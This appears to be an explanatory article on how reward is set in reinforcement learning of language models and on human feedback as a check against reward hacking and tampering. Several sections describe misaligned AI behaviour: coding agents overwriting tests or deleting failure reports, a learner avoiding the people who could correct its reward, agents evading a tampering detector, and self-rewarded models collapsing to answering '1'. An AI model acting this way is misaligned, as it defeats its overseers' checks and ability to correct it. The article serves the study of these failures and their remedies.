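# Human feedback as an outside check on AI systems that optimise their own reward

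## How a model's reward is set, and where people enter

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. A scoring procedure turns the system's behaviour into a number, and the training software adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after a first phase in which the model learns to predict text. The method makes a system better at whatever the score measures. If the system also produces the score, or can change how it is produced, the score can rise while the work gets worse. One safeguard is to have people judge samples of the output and control the settings that turn judgements into a score. How much protection this gives depends on where in the process people are involved.

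### The training cycle

The model being trained is called the *policy*. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues describe a policy as a mapping from the history (everything that has happened so far) to probabilities for the next action. For a language model, the history is the user's prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next piece of text. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the policy to increase.

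Designers can seldom write down what they want as a formula, so the reward is nearly always a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r\*(x, y) for the value that designers really place on output y in response to prompt x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy. The difference is the proxy gap:

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

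A proxy reward does harm when it ranks a worse output above a better one, because training then favours the worse one. The same error in every output's score would do no harm, because the ranking would not change.

*ReSyn* (2026) describes one training cycle for problems with checkable answers. The software draws a question, the policy generates a group of candidate answers, and a grader gives each candidate a 1 or a 0. An update then raises the probability of the candidates that earned a 1 and lowers that of the rest, before the cycle repeats with another question. The update uses only the scores, not the reasons for them, so it reinforces any feature that tends to accompany reward, even an irrelevant one.

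Most recipes add a leash. The policy π maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the starting model, the KL divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. With a high β the policy stays close to home and gains little. With a low β it can wander into kinds of output that the grader has never met. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, reports that stronger optimisation and more capable models can both widen the gap between the proxy and the intended reward.

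### Four places a reward can come from

People cannot score every output of a training run, so they score some, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their verdicts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the classic account, describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the predecessor to ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model learned from these pairs to score each response, so that the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response. OpenAI then used these scores to train InstructGPT on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. In tests, the reward model picked the preferred response 72.4% of the time for labellers whose data had trained it, and 69.6% for labellers whose data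 had not. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

**A program can set the reward by checking answers.** *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a checking function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on rewards for correct answers and correct format, and its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Checkers make mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a checker as a noisy channel with one error rate for accepting wrong answers and another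 for rejecting right ones.

An **LLM judge** is a language model that reads the output, often with a rubric, and returns a score. This works for essays and advice, where no program can check the answer. Wang and colleagues point out that the reward then reflects the judge's blind spots and preferences in language. The policy can learn to exploit these. The judge may be a separate model, or it may be the policy itself under a different prompt, in which case the reward is called a *self-reward*.

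Some methods base the reward on **the model's own agreement or confidence**, and no person or other system judges the answer. *TTVS* (2026) uses a majority vote. It samples several answers, takes the most common as the label, and gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches it and 0 to the others. If six samples in ten give 15 and the correct answer is 12, the six wrong answers each get a reward of 1. Other methods use the model's confidence instead of a vote. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward equal to log π(y | x), the log-probability that the policy assigns to its own response. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) describes a more local measure of how sharply the model's probability concentrates on a few candidates at each step of the text. Researchers disagree about how safe such signals are. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction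 Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a corrupted consensus reinforces itself, while *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) aims to explain when self-generated rewards can replace verification.

Working systems combine these sources. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the first reinforcement-learning stage for DeepSeek's final R1 model used only rule-based rewards, for accuracy, format and consistent use of one language. A later stage added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety.

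### The training configuration

The choice of mixture is one of the settings that make up the *training configuration*, which is everything that determines the reward apart from the individual judgements. The examples below come from the InstructGPT project, which documented its choices in unusual detail.

| Part | What it can change | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | What the policy practises, and which faults have a chance to show | Took most prompts from customers trying out earlier models |
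| Rubric | What counts as good | Told labellers to reward humility about what one knows; the researchers suspect that this produced a model that hedges too much |
| Grader | Who or what reads the output, and which errors slip past | Used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable |
| Weights | How much each ingredient of the reward counts, including the KL penalty | Found that a heavier KL penalty cut the reward and still did not restore all the benchmark scores that training had lowered |
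| Choice of outputs to label | Where people look | Took most comparisons from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning |
| Stopping rule | How far the policy can push the proxy | Trained the first-stage model for 16 passes over the data, although the usual error measure worsened after one, because human ratings improved with further training |

Each of these settings can alter the reward without changing any human judgement. Suppose that people rate one answer 9 for style and 3 for accuracy, and another 5 for style and 8 for accuracy. With 70% of the weight on style and 30% on accuracy, the stylish answer wins by 7.2 to 5.9. If the weights are swapped, it loses by 4.8 to 7.1. The same honest ratings therefore train the policy to favour style in the first case and accuracy in the second.

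In some systems the policy already controls part of the configuration. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* lists more than a dozen recent "self-play" projects in which the model writes its own tasks, and only some of them check the data the model generates.

### Three jobs for people

The phrase "human in the loop" covers three jobs: supplying judgements, controlling the configuration, and deciding whether to keep a trained model. A loop may have people doing only one of these jobs.

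In the InstructGPT project, contractors supplied the judgements, OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and customers shaped the tasks through the prompts they typed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the model therefore reflects the preferences of these particular people under these particular instructions, and does not claim that they are the right people to ask. The researchers chose the final version of the first-stage model by its reward-model score rather than by human ratings. People did rate the later models, on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training.

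By contrast, no person rated R1-Zero's outputs during training. People chose the questions and wrote the reward rules beforehand, and they examined the outputs afterwards. Guo and colleagues found text that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within an answer. The reward did not penalise either fault because it depended only on whether answers were correct and in the right format. People caught the faults by reviewing the finished model, and DeepSeek then built R1 with a language-consistency reward and further stages of training.

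A company could also buy thousands of human ratings, let an AI agent choose the rubric and the weights, and release whichever model scores highest on an automatic test. The many people giving ratings would have little say over the resulting model.

### What makes a check external

A pupil marks his own exam using a key he wrote. He believes that 7 × 8 is 54, so he writes 54 in both the key and his answer and gives himself full marks. Stricter marking will not help, because the answer and the key contain the same mistake, and more practice will only make him faster and more confident. A teacher with her own key would find the error at once, but if he keeps revising from his own marks instead of her corrections, he will go on writing 54.

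*External calibration* means comparing the reward with outside judgements and correcting it where they differ. This requires judgements that the policy cannot influence, and they must be able to change the reward.

Many checks either come from outside the policy or change the reward, but not both. *TRUER* (2026) discusses methods that train a separate verifier on the answers most of the policy's samples agree on. That verifier changes the reward, but its standard for a right answer comes from the policy. InstructGPT's second group of labellers produced no training data, so their ratings checked the finished model but never entered its reward. An *audit set*, a collection of outputs that people have judged and that is kept out of training, likewise has no effect on the reward until someone who controls the configuration acts on the results.

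*TRUER* proposes a method that satisfies both requirements, at least at the start. The method trains a correcting model on labelled problems that do not overlap with the target problems, emphasising cases where the majority answer is wrong or a minority answer is right. It then freezes the corrector and uses it to adjust the policy's self-generated rewards. Freezing keeps the policy from influencing the corrector, but the corrector also receives no new labels, so it may miss a type of error that was absent from the labelled problems.

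*Human-in-the-loop data collection* addresses that weakness by gathering fresh judgements during training. The InstructGPT recipe allows developers to collect comparisons on the current best policy, train a new reward model on them, and then train a new policy. But fresh judgements are harder to keep independent, because the policy's own text can persuade the raters who read it. Independence can be defined exactly in terms of cause and effect, and it is harder to secure than the example of the teacher suggests.

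### Hacking and tampering

*Reward hacking* is scoring well on the proxy reward without doing what the designers intended. A pupil does this by memorising the phrases the examiner looks for without understanding them. *Reward tampering* is changing the process that produces the reward, as a pupil would by altering the mark book.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) limits tampering to improper influence on the reward process itself and explicitly excludes gaming a reward function. An agent can tamper with the code that computes the reward, the feedback that trains or updates that code, or the information the code receives about the world. It can tamper with feedback by influencing the people who provide it. Everitt and colleagues mention, without endorsing, the hypothesis that social media algorithms shift their users'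 moods to collect more "likes". If the hypothesis is true, these algorithms are tampering with the source of their own reward.

Both behaviours occur in current language models. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites coding agents that tamper by overwriting the tests meant to check their programs or deleting the lines that would report a failure. The paper itself studies gaming on reasoning tasks, where models find outputs that satisfy the checker without doing the reasoning the task was supposed to require. Authors use the terms differently. Wang and colleagues class tampering as the kind of reward hacking that works through tools, logs and tests, which is sensible because an agent that rewrites its tests does score well without doing the job. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A more accurate grader helps only against gaming, and locking the grader's files helps only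 against tampering.

### The case for taking people out

Human judgement is expensive, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one labeller each because of the cost. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, says program-checked rewards have the advantage of removing the expense of collecting preferences, the subjectivity of raters and the need to train a reward model. Fu and colleagues also cite cost in arguing for self-reward, and add that a model that learns from people's verdicts may never get past people's cognitive limits.

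The cost argument is sound for a full training signal, but it gives little indication of how many labels a check needs. Human feedback has also sometimes been a small part of a model's total cost. OpenAI's researchers estimated that InstructGPT's data and training runs cost a fraction of what GPT-3, the underlying model, had cost. The two training stages used less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3's training did.

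The argument about a ceiling conflates two uses of people, writing examples and rating outcomes. Guo and colleagues say that human-written examples of reasoning cap a model's performance, which is plausible, since training a model to imitate worked solutions does little to make it find better ones. Leike and colleagues base their proposal on ratings instead. They assume that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it, so people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves. Guo and colleagues still list a "reliable verifier" among their method's requirements.

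When judging a task is as hard as doing it, human feedback is limited by what people can do themselves. Leike and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no question, where a person who cannot work out the answer cannot mark it either. They suggest requiring an explanation along with the answer, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

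## Theory: what goes wrong when an agent can influence the reward it learns

Human judgements can correct a reward during training, but they also give the policy something new to influence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. People's answers determine what counts as success, so the agent can raise its score by doing better work or by steering people towards an easier standard. The paper defines a strict and a looser sense in which the learned reward can be beyond the agent's control.

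### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

The agent's policy is π, and h is a complete history of its actions and observations. An environment, μ, sets the probability of each observation after each action. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts from a prior, ξ, which gives each candidate environment a probability. A reward function, R, assigns a number to every complete history.

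A *reward-learning process*, ρ, is a rule that turns a history into probabilities for the candidate reward functions, written P(R | h, ρ). With human feedback, the history includes people's answers, and ρ is the procedure that converts them into a reward. The agent maximises its expected score under whichever reward function it ends up with:

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

An action affects the history h, so it can raise the agent's expected reward in two ways. It can lead to a good result, which raises R(h), or it can shift probability towards reward functions that give high rewards, which changes P(R | h, ρ).

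A process is *uninfluenceable* if the learned reward depends only on facts about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives each environment its own probabilities for the reward functions, such that for every history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

The agent's behaviour affects what it learns about the reward only through P(μ | h, ξ), its estimate of which environment it is in. Its actions can change how soon it finds the right reward function, but not which reward function is right.

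A process is *unriggable* if the expected learned reward is the same whatever the agent does. Write e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R for the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. Then the sum

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · e(h)

must not depend on π, either at the start or from any point partway through. Every uninfluenceable process passes this test, because no one can expect evidence about a fixed fact to push their estimate in a direction chosen beforehand. Some processes pass the test and are still open to influence. (Everitt and colleagues describe the looser condition under the name "uninfluenceable", so the vocabulary of the two papers does not match exactly.)

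### One question, two parents

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent which career to value. The parent answers "banker" or "doctor", and the child adopts that answer permanently. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, whichever parent the child asks. The examples that follow keep this learning rule fixed and vary only the prior over the parents' answers.

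Suppose the parents always agree, with an even chance that both say banker or both say doctor. The process is then uninfluenceable, because the rule η can assign the banker reward to one world and the doctor reward to the other. Asking either parent reveals which world the child lives in and has an expected payoff of 5.5.

If all four pairs of answers are instead equally likely, each parent says banker half the time, so the expected payoff is still 5.5 whichever parent the child asks, and the process is unriggable. But it is no longer uninfluenceable, because of the mixed world where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of the banker reward, so η has to assign that reward to every world in which she says banker, including the mixed one. By the same reasoning, a child who asks the father and hears "doctor"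 becomes certain of the doctor reward, so η has to assign that reward to the mixed world too. No η can do both, so in the mixed world there is no fact about the right career until the child picks a parent.

Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor. Asking her yields a reward of 10 and asking him yields 1. The child can choose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask, which makes the learning process riggable. The child is also no longer learning in any ordinary sense, since it already knew both answers.

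Suppose the example is changed slightly, so that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. Asking the father is now better by both the banker's standard (10 against 9) and the doctor's (1 against 0). The child still asks the mother, because asking her earns 9 by the banker's standard, while asking the father earns only 1 by the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way. They also prove that, for any riggable process, the reward functions can be replaced, without changing the structure of the process, so that the agent does make such a sacrifice.

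### Manipulation that leaves the average unchanged

An unriggable learning process still permits a crude kind of manipulation. For example, a coin toss will decide which side an agent plays in a chess game. If it lands heads, the agent plays white and earns 1 if white wins; if tails, it plays black and earns 1 if white does not win. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps anyway, because it can then earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

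The agent has changed which standard applies in which game, while the average standard has stayed the same. Someone who monitored a training run by checking that the mix of standards stayed constant would miss this.

The theorem that links the two properties needs reading with the same care. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one that gives the same expected reward function after every history, if the set of possible environments is large enough. In the case of the four equally likely answer pairs, the construction assigns these rewards to the four worlds:

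| Mother's answer | Father's answer | Reward function assigned | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | 3/2 banker − 1/2 doctor | 14.5 |
| Banker | Doctor | 1/2 banker + 1/2 doctor | 5.5 |
| Doctor | Banker | 1/2 banker + 1/2 doctor | 5.5 |
| Doctor | Doctor | 3/2 doctor − 1/2 banker | −3.5 |

A child who hears "banker" from the mother is in one of the top two worlds, and the average of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10. One who hears "doctor" from her averages 5.5 and −3.5, which gives 1. The father's answers give the same averages. The agent therefore behaves as before, although neither parent ever recommended a career worth −3.5. By the same theorem, there is an uninfluenceable process that would make the chess agent lose on purpose. "Uninfluenceable" means only that the agent can't control the standard, which can still be wrong.

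### The counterfactual repair

Any learning process can become uninfluenceable if the designers change the question. Instead of asking what people will say after the agent has acted, the process asks what they would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default policy d:

P(R | η_d, μ) = Σ_h P(h | d, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

The formula does not include the agent's actual policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. If an agent must maximise whatever reward someone will write in the envelope in an hour's time, it can write the message itself. If it must instead maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it learns nothing about that reward from a message it wrote itself.

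They tested the repair on a small grid, with the money one step north of the start, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Every turn reduces the reward by 0.1. A learner that has not yet asked anyone receives the average of the two reward functions. The repaired learner's default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer serves as the true standard.

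| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its nominal score | Its true score | Repaired learner's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Walks to the mother, then back for the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking anyone | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

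The middle row is the most worrying for human oversight. As long as the learner asks nobody, the money is worth 5, half of 10. Asking once would settle the answer as "doctor" and leave it with a reward of at most 1, so it learns to avoid the people who could correct it. This happens partly because the experimenters chose to give reward while the standard was unresolved. A training team makes a similar choice when it keeps rewarding outputs while its human labels are late.

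The repair requires someone to specify the default policy, and the agent must predict answers to questions that nobody asked. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent may disregard a real correction if people would not have made it under the default policy.

### Three causal routes to a false reward

Everitt and colleagues draw these problems as *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and symbols mark the agent's decisions and rewards. The agent may have a reason to use any chain of arrows that leads from an action to a reward. The intended chain runs from the action through the state of the world to the reward, while tampering uses a different chain.

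Their running example is a robot on a grid that should carry diamonds, and not rocks, to a goal area.

| Target of tampering | Chain of causes | Example on the grid | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | action → reward function → reward | Stepping on tiles that make rocks count as valuable | Evaluate plans with the present reward function |
| Feedback | action → feedback → reward function → reward | Consulting a fool who approves of everything, instead of an expert | Treat feedback only as evidence |
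| Inputs | action → sensor → observation → reward | Covering the camera with pictures of diamonds | Base the reward on the agent's estimate of the world, not on the camera image |

An agent with write access to its scoring code can increase its reward by changing its reward function. One remedy is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function, so that changing the function does not increase a plan's score. This remedy has two versions. In the first, the agent considers how a later change would alter its own behaviour, which gives it a reason to prevent the change. In the example, the robot starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks, so this version avoids the user who would correct it and keeps collecting rocks. In the second version, the agent ignores the effects of later changes, so it does not resist correction and ends up gathering diamonds. However, it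 also has no reason to keep the channel to its user working.

For feedback, the most ambitious remedy is *direct learning*. The designers define the reward by the user's intended reward function, Θ\*, which the agent never observes. Ratings, comparisons and instructions, D, are evidence about Θ\* and have no other bearing on the reward. Approval from the fool then gains the agent nothing, because the fool would have approved whatever the user intended. Under three assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative:

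- The feedback has no side effects on the world. Public star ratings that bring in customers would break this assumption.
- The user's intentions do not affect how the world develops, so feedback about them carries no useful information on other matters.
- The reward does not depend on the feedback itself. An agent that earns points for receiving praise breaks this one.

To learn from feedback, the agent also needs a likelihood, P(D | Θ\*, S, A), and this requirement is harder to meet. The likelihood is the probability of each piece of feedback D given the user's intentions Θ\*, the situation S and what the agent has just done, A. It cannot be learned from data because nobody observes Θ\*, so the designers have to specify it, including how people respond after the agent has misled them.

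Suppose raters approve 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. Starting from even odds, one approval makes an answer 82% likely to be good (0.9 divided by 1.1). If the policy learns to write bad answers that also win approval 90% of the time, an approval carries no information and the probability stays at 50%. An agent that still uses the old likelihood calculates 82%, and further approvals make it more confident. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent trusts an expert and a fool equally and averages their answers.

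Even a perfect likelihood leaves a reason to extract information from people, and they mention an agent that interrogates its user by force.

### Decoupled approval

Direct learning requires a model of how tampering distorts feedback. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) avoid the need for one in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* by changing which action the feedback is about. Ordinarily, an agent receives feedback on the action it has just taken, so an action that corrupts the feedback inflates its own score. In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, asks the supervisor about the other, k, and updates the policy using the feedback on k. Approval here means an overall judgement that already includes long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximise the next judgement.

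In a situation s, the agent sees

δ(s, k) + c(s′)

where δ is the supervisor's real approval of k, and c is the corruption in s′, the situation that results from carrying out a. Take two actions: honest work, with an approval of 1, and tampering, with an approval of 0, which adds 10 to the next piece of feedback. Under ordinary training, work scores 1 and tampering scores 10. Now let the policy choose each half the time under decoupled approval. Whatever the agent asks about, it has a 50% chance of having just tampered, so corruption adds 5 on average to both queries. Work scores 6 and tampering 5, and the difference is exactly the supervisor's preference. Uesato and colleagues prove the general version for a standard training algorithm: the expected update equals the one that uncorrupted feedback would give.

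The experiment placed agents in a simulated 3D world where their task was to collect apples. The simulation stored each feedback value as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could push or throw.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, plus a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
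| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came with approval feedback, before any decoupling. An agent that maximises only the next verdict has no reason to set up future opportunities for tampering. The detector's results show a risk in plans to catch tampering and penalise it. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a separate agent that it had not trained on. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to nudge the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off in 46% of episodes.

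In the experiment, the approval came not from human supervisors but from a neural network that had learned the task from true rewards, and the results average two training runs. The proof also assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback on every query, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback on queries about those same actions.

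Suppose tampering adds its 10 points only to queries about tampering. If the policy tampers with probability p, a query about tampering scores 10p on average and a query about work scores 1. Training favours work when p is below 10% and tampering when p is above it. This fits their suggestion that the method may still work as long as such actions are rare.

Written answers are a harder case because a person has to read an answer to judge it. A persuasive answer can therefore affect its own mark even if the agent never "carries it out", and it gets the 10 points on every such query, however rare those queries are. Decoupling does little against an answer that persuades its reader to give it a high mark, although it helps against an act that distorts all later marking.

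### What follows for people who control the configuration

People who adjust tasks, rubrics and weights during a run are in the position of the parents, because their decisions are part of the learning process and depend partly on what the policy has produced. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process humans can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, which poses a difficulty for a safeguard that relies on people modifying the reward at run time.

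Human control over the reward helps only if the agent's actions do not steer people's decisions. Suppose a team has to choose how much weight to give accuracy relative to style. It could ask customers who have never used the model how much an error would harm them, and the model cannot influence their answers. It could instead ask customers who have used the model for a month, but their taste for fluent wrong answers may come from using it. The team has the same authority in both cases, but it relies on a judgement independent of the model only in the first.

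Rules that respond to the policy's conduct are less clear-cut. If a team raises the weight on accuracy whenever spot checks turn up many errors, the policy can keep the lenient weight by making fewer errors or by hiding them. The rule is riggable in the formal sense in both cases, so the definition does not distinguish a sensible response to bad work from a decision the policy has manipulated. They differ in whether the policy can affect the checkers' findings other than by doing better work. Selecting outputs at random and giving checkers access to independent facts both limit the policy's other means of influence.

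A team could also approximate the counterfactual repair by basing its rubric on people's reactions to an older, frozen model. But the team would then miss faults that only the current policy has, and catching those is the main reason to collect fresh judgements.

### The objection from training without planning

The definitions assume an agent that knows the relevant probabilities and picks the best policy, but much training only reinforces behaviour that scored well. On this view, the pitfalls apply to a hypothetical agent that plans, because a process that only selects behaviour cannot plan to manipulate its graders.

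The experiments count against the strong form of this objection. The learner that avoided both parents used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each situation. The agents that pushed the blocks also learned by trial and error. None of them needed a plan, because once a learner happens to take an action that inflates its score, an ordinary update makes that action more likely.

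Uesato and colleagues define an incentive by which way each update pushes the policy on average and where the policy settles, without reference to beliefs or goals. The reward alone does not determine either. Their Q-learning version of decoupled approval needs a correction for how often the agent asks about each action, and leaving it out raised tampering from 12% to 19% of episodes with the same feedback. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to its reward function, while some variants of SARSA, a closely related algorithm, may take them into account. Whether training produces resistance to correction may therefore depend on details of the update rule unrelated to human values.

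The objection does limit which kinds of influence to expect, because selection can reinforce only behaviour that occurs during training and receives credit for its effects. The agents that maximised the next verdict without decoupling tampered when blocks lay on their way to the apples, but did not seek out the blocks. In the InstructGPT recipe, an answer that wins over its rater teaches the reward model to score similar answers highly, and training then produces more of them. An answer that makes the rater more lenient towards other, later answers gets no credit for that. So selection alone favours answers that persuade raters to score those same answers highly, and does much less to favour behaviour that gradually makes raters more lenient. This limit weakens when training scores a long interaction as a whole, because early steps that make the rater more lenient then share the credit for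 the higher score.

Selection can also produce a model that plans. Uesato and colleagues analyse the training algorithm and regard analysing the models it produces as an open problem. They also leave open whether a policy that never tampered under well-designed checks might tamper in situations its training did not cover.

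## Theory and experiments: rewards taken from a model's own agreement or confidence

When a model's reward comes from its own agreement or confidence, the policy has no people to influence, but it controls every judgement used to train it. If the model votes on its own answers, each update changes the answers against which later ones are judged. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) derives the outcome of this process for a single problem. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "unsupervised" means that nobody supplies the true answers.) Long training runs have had worse outcomes than the derivation implies.

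### How a majority vote becomes a reward

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained models on their own majority votes. In each round they drew 16 problems without their answers, sampled 32 solutions to each problem from the current policy, rewarded the solutions that gave the most common final answer, and updated the policy once.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with a vote among its own answers can improve it because the vote is often more accurate than a single answer. If 40% of the samples give the right answer and the other 60% are spread over thirty different mistakes, a vote among 32 samples is almost always right. The reward then teaches the model to give on every attempt the answer it used to reach only by pooling its attempts.

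A majority vote gives the wrong label when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this happens on a sharply larger share of questions as difficulty rises. The labels are therefore least reliable on the hardest questions, where the model has most to learn.

### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues start from the usual objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence. They hold the label fixed for one step and measure the divergence from the current policy, π_k. The best policy for that step gives each output y a probability proportional to

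π_k(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

An output that matches the vote has a reward of 1, so its weight grows by a factor of e^(1/β). Every other output has a reward of 0 and keeps its old weight. If p is the majority answer's share of the probability before the step, its share afterwards is

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

and dividing by 1 − p′ gives the odds:

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

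Each idealised step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, which is about 2.72 when β = 1. The table tracks a majority answer that starts with a share of 0.40 and a less popular rival that starts with 0.20.

| Idealised step | Odds of the majority answer | Its share | The rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 4.93 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
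| 3 | 13.39 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

Three steps change the model's answers in the same way whether or not the majority answer is right. Accuracy rises from 40% to 93% if the majority answer is right, but falls from 20% to 2% if the rival is right.

The theorem extends this to an unlimited number of steps under two assumptions:

- The majority answer never changes after the first vote.
- Every update raises that answer's share. The proof needs slightly more, namely that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the idealised optimum.

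The probability of the answer that won the first vote then converges to 1. In the ideal case, the total probability of all other answers is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) at each step. The final policy gives only the winning answer, but it still reaches that answer by different lines of reasoning, in the same proportions as the original model.

To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 updates. Ordinary training uses far fewer samples, which makes the first assumption less reliable. If two answers have true shares of 55% and 45%, the less likely one still wins about 39% of eight-sample votes, with ties settled at random, so chance in the early votes can decide which answer takes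 over.

The derivation also updates the KL penalty's reference model at every step. If the reference were always the original model and β = 1, the share in the table would stop rising at 0.64. But Shafayat and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.001, which is far too low to limit a share in practice.

Taken literally, the theorem limits accuracy on the training problems to that of the first vote. If that vote is right on 60% of them, accuracy should settle at 60% rather than fall to nearly zero.

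### Early gains, then one answer to everything

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition exams. At its peak, self-rewarded training roughly doubled the model's accuracy with each set. When the model trained on MATH, a standard collection of 12,000 training problems, or on 919 older competition problems, its peak accuracy was essentially the same as with training on true answers.

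The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,400 harder problems. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three quarters of the final accuracy of the run trained on true answers, then collapsed while that run kept improving. As accuracy fell, the self-reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every prompt with a few incoherent fragments and the boxed answer "1".

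That reply earns the maximum reward in this training, because if all 32 samples say 1, all 32 match the majority, whatever the question is. Shafayat and colleagues call this reward hacking. It also follows the causal path that Everitt and colleagues draw for feedback tampering, since the policy's own outputs change the label used to score them.

Qwen3-14B-Base, twice the size, also collapsed on DAPO, and the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the data. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes the end state in more detail for Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with majority voting. The average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered 1 to almost every problem, which was correct for about 2.4% of them.

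### Five self-rewards on one small model

A majority vote works only if software can compare the answers. Confidence rewards don't require this, because they score the probabilities the model assigns to *tokens*, the short pieces of text it writes one at a time. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with a majority vote and with four confidence rewards, tuning the settings separately for each.

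| Self-reward | What raises it | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the commonest answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of the probabilities of all tokens written | Ever shorter answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |

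The last three failures follow from the formulas. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, while a hundred such tokens have a product of 0.00003, so the probability reward favours short outputs regardless of content. Averaging removes that penalty on length but rewards repetition. Once a model has written the same phrase several times, it can predict the next repetition with near certainty, and each repetition improves the average.

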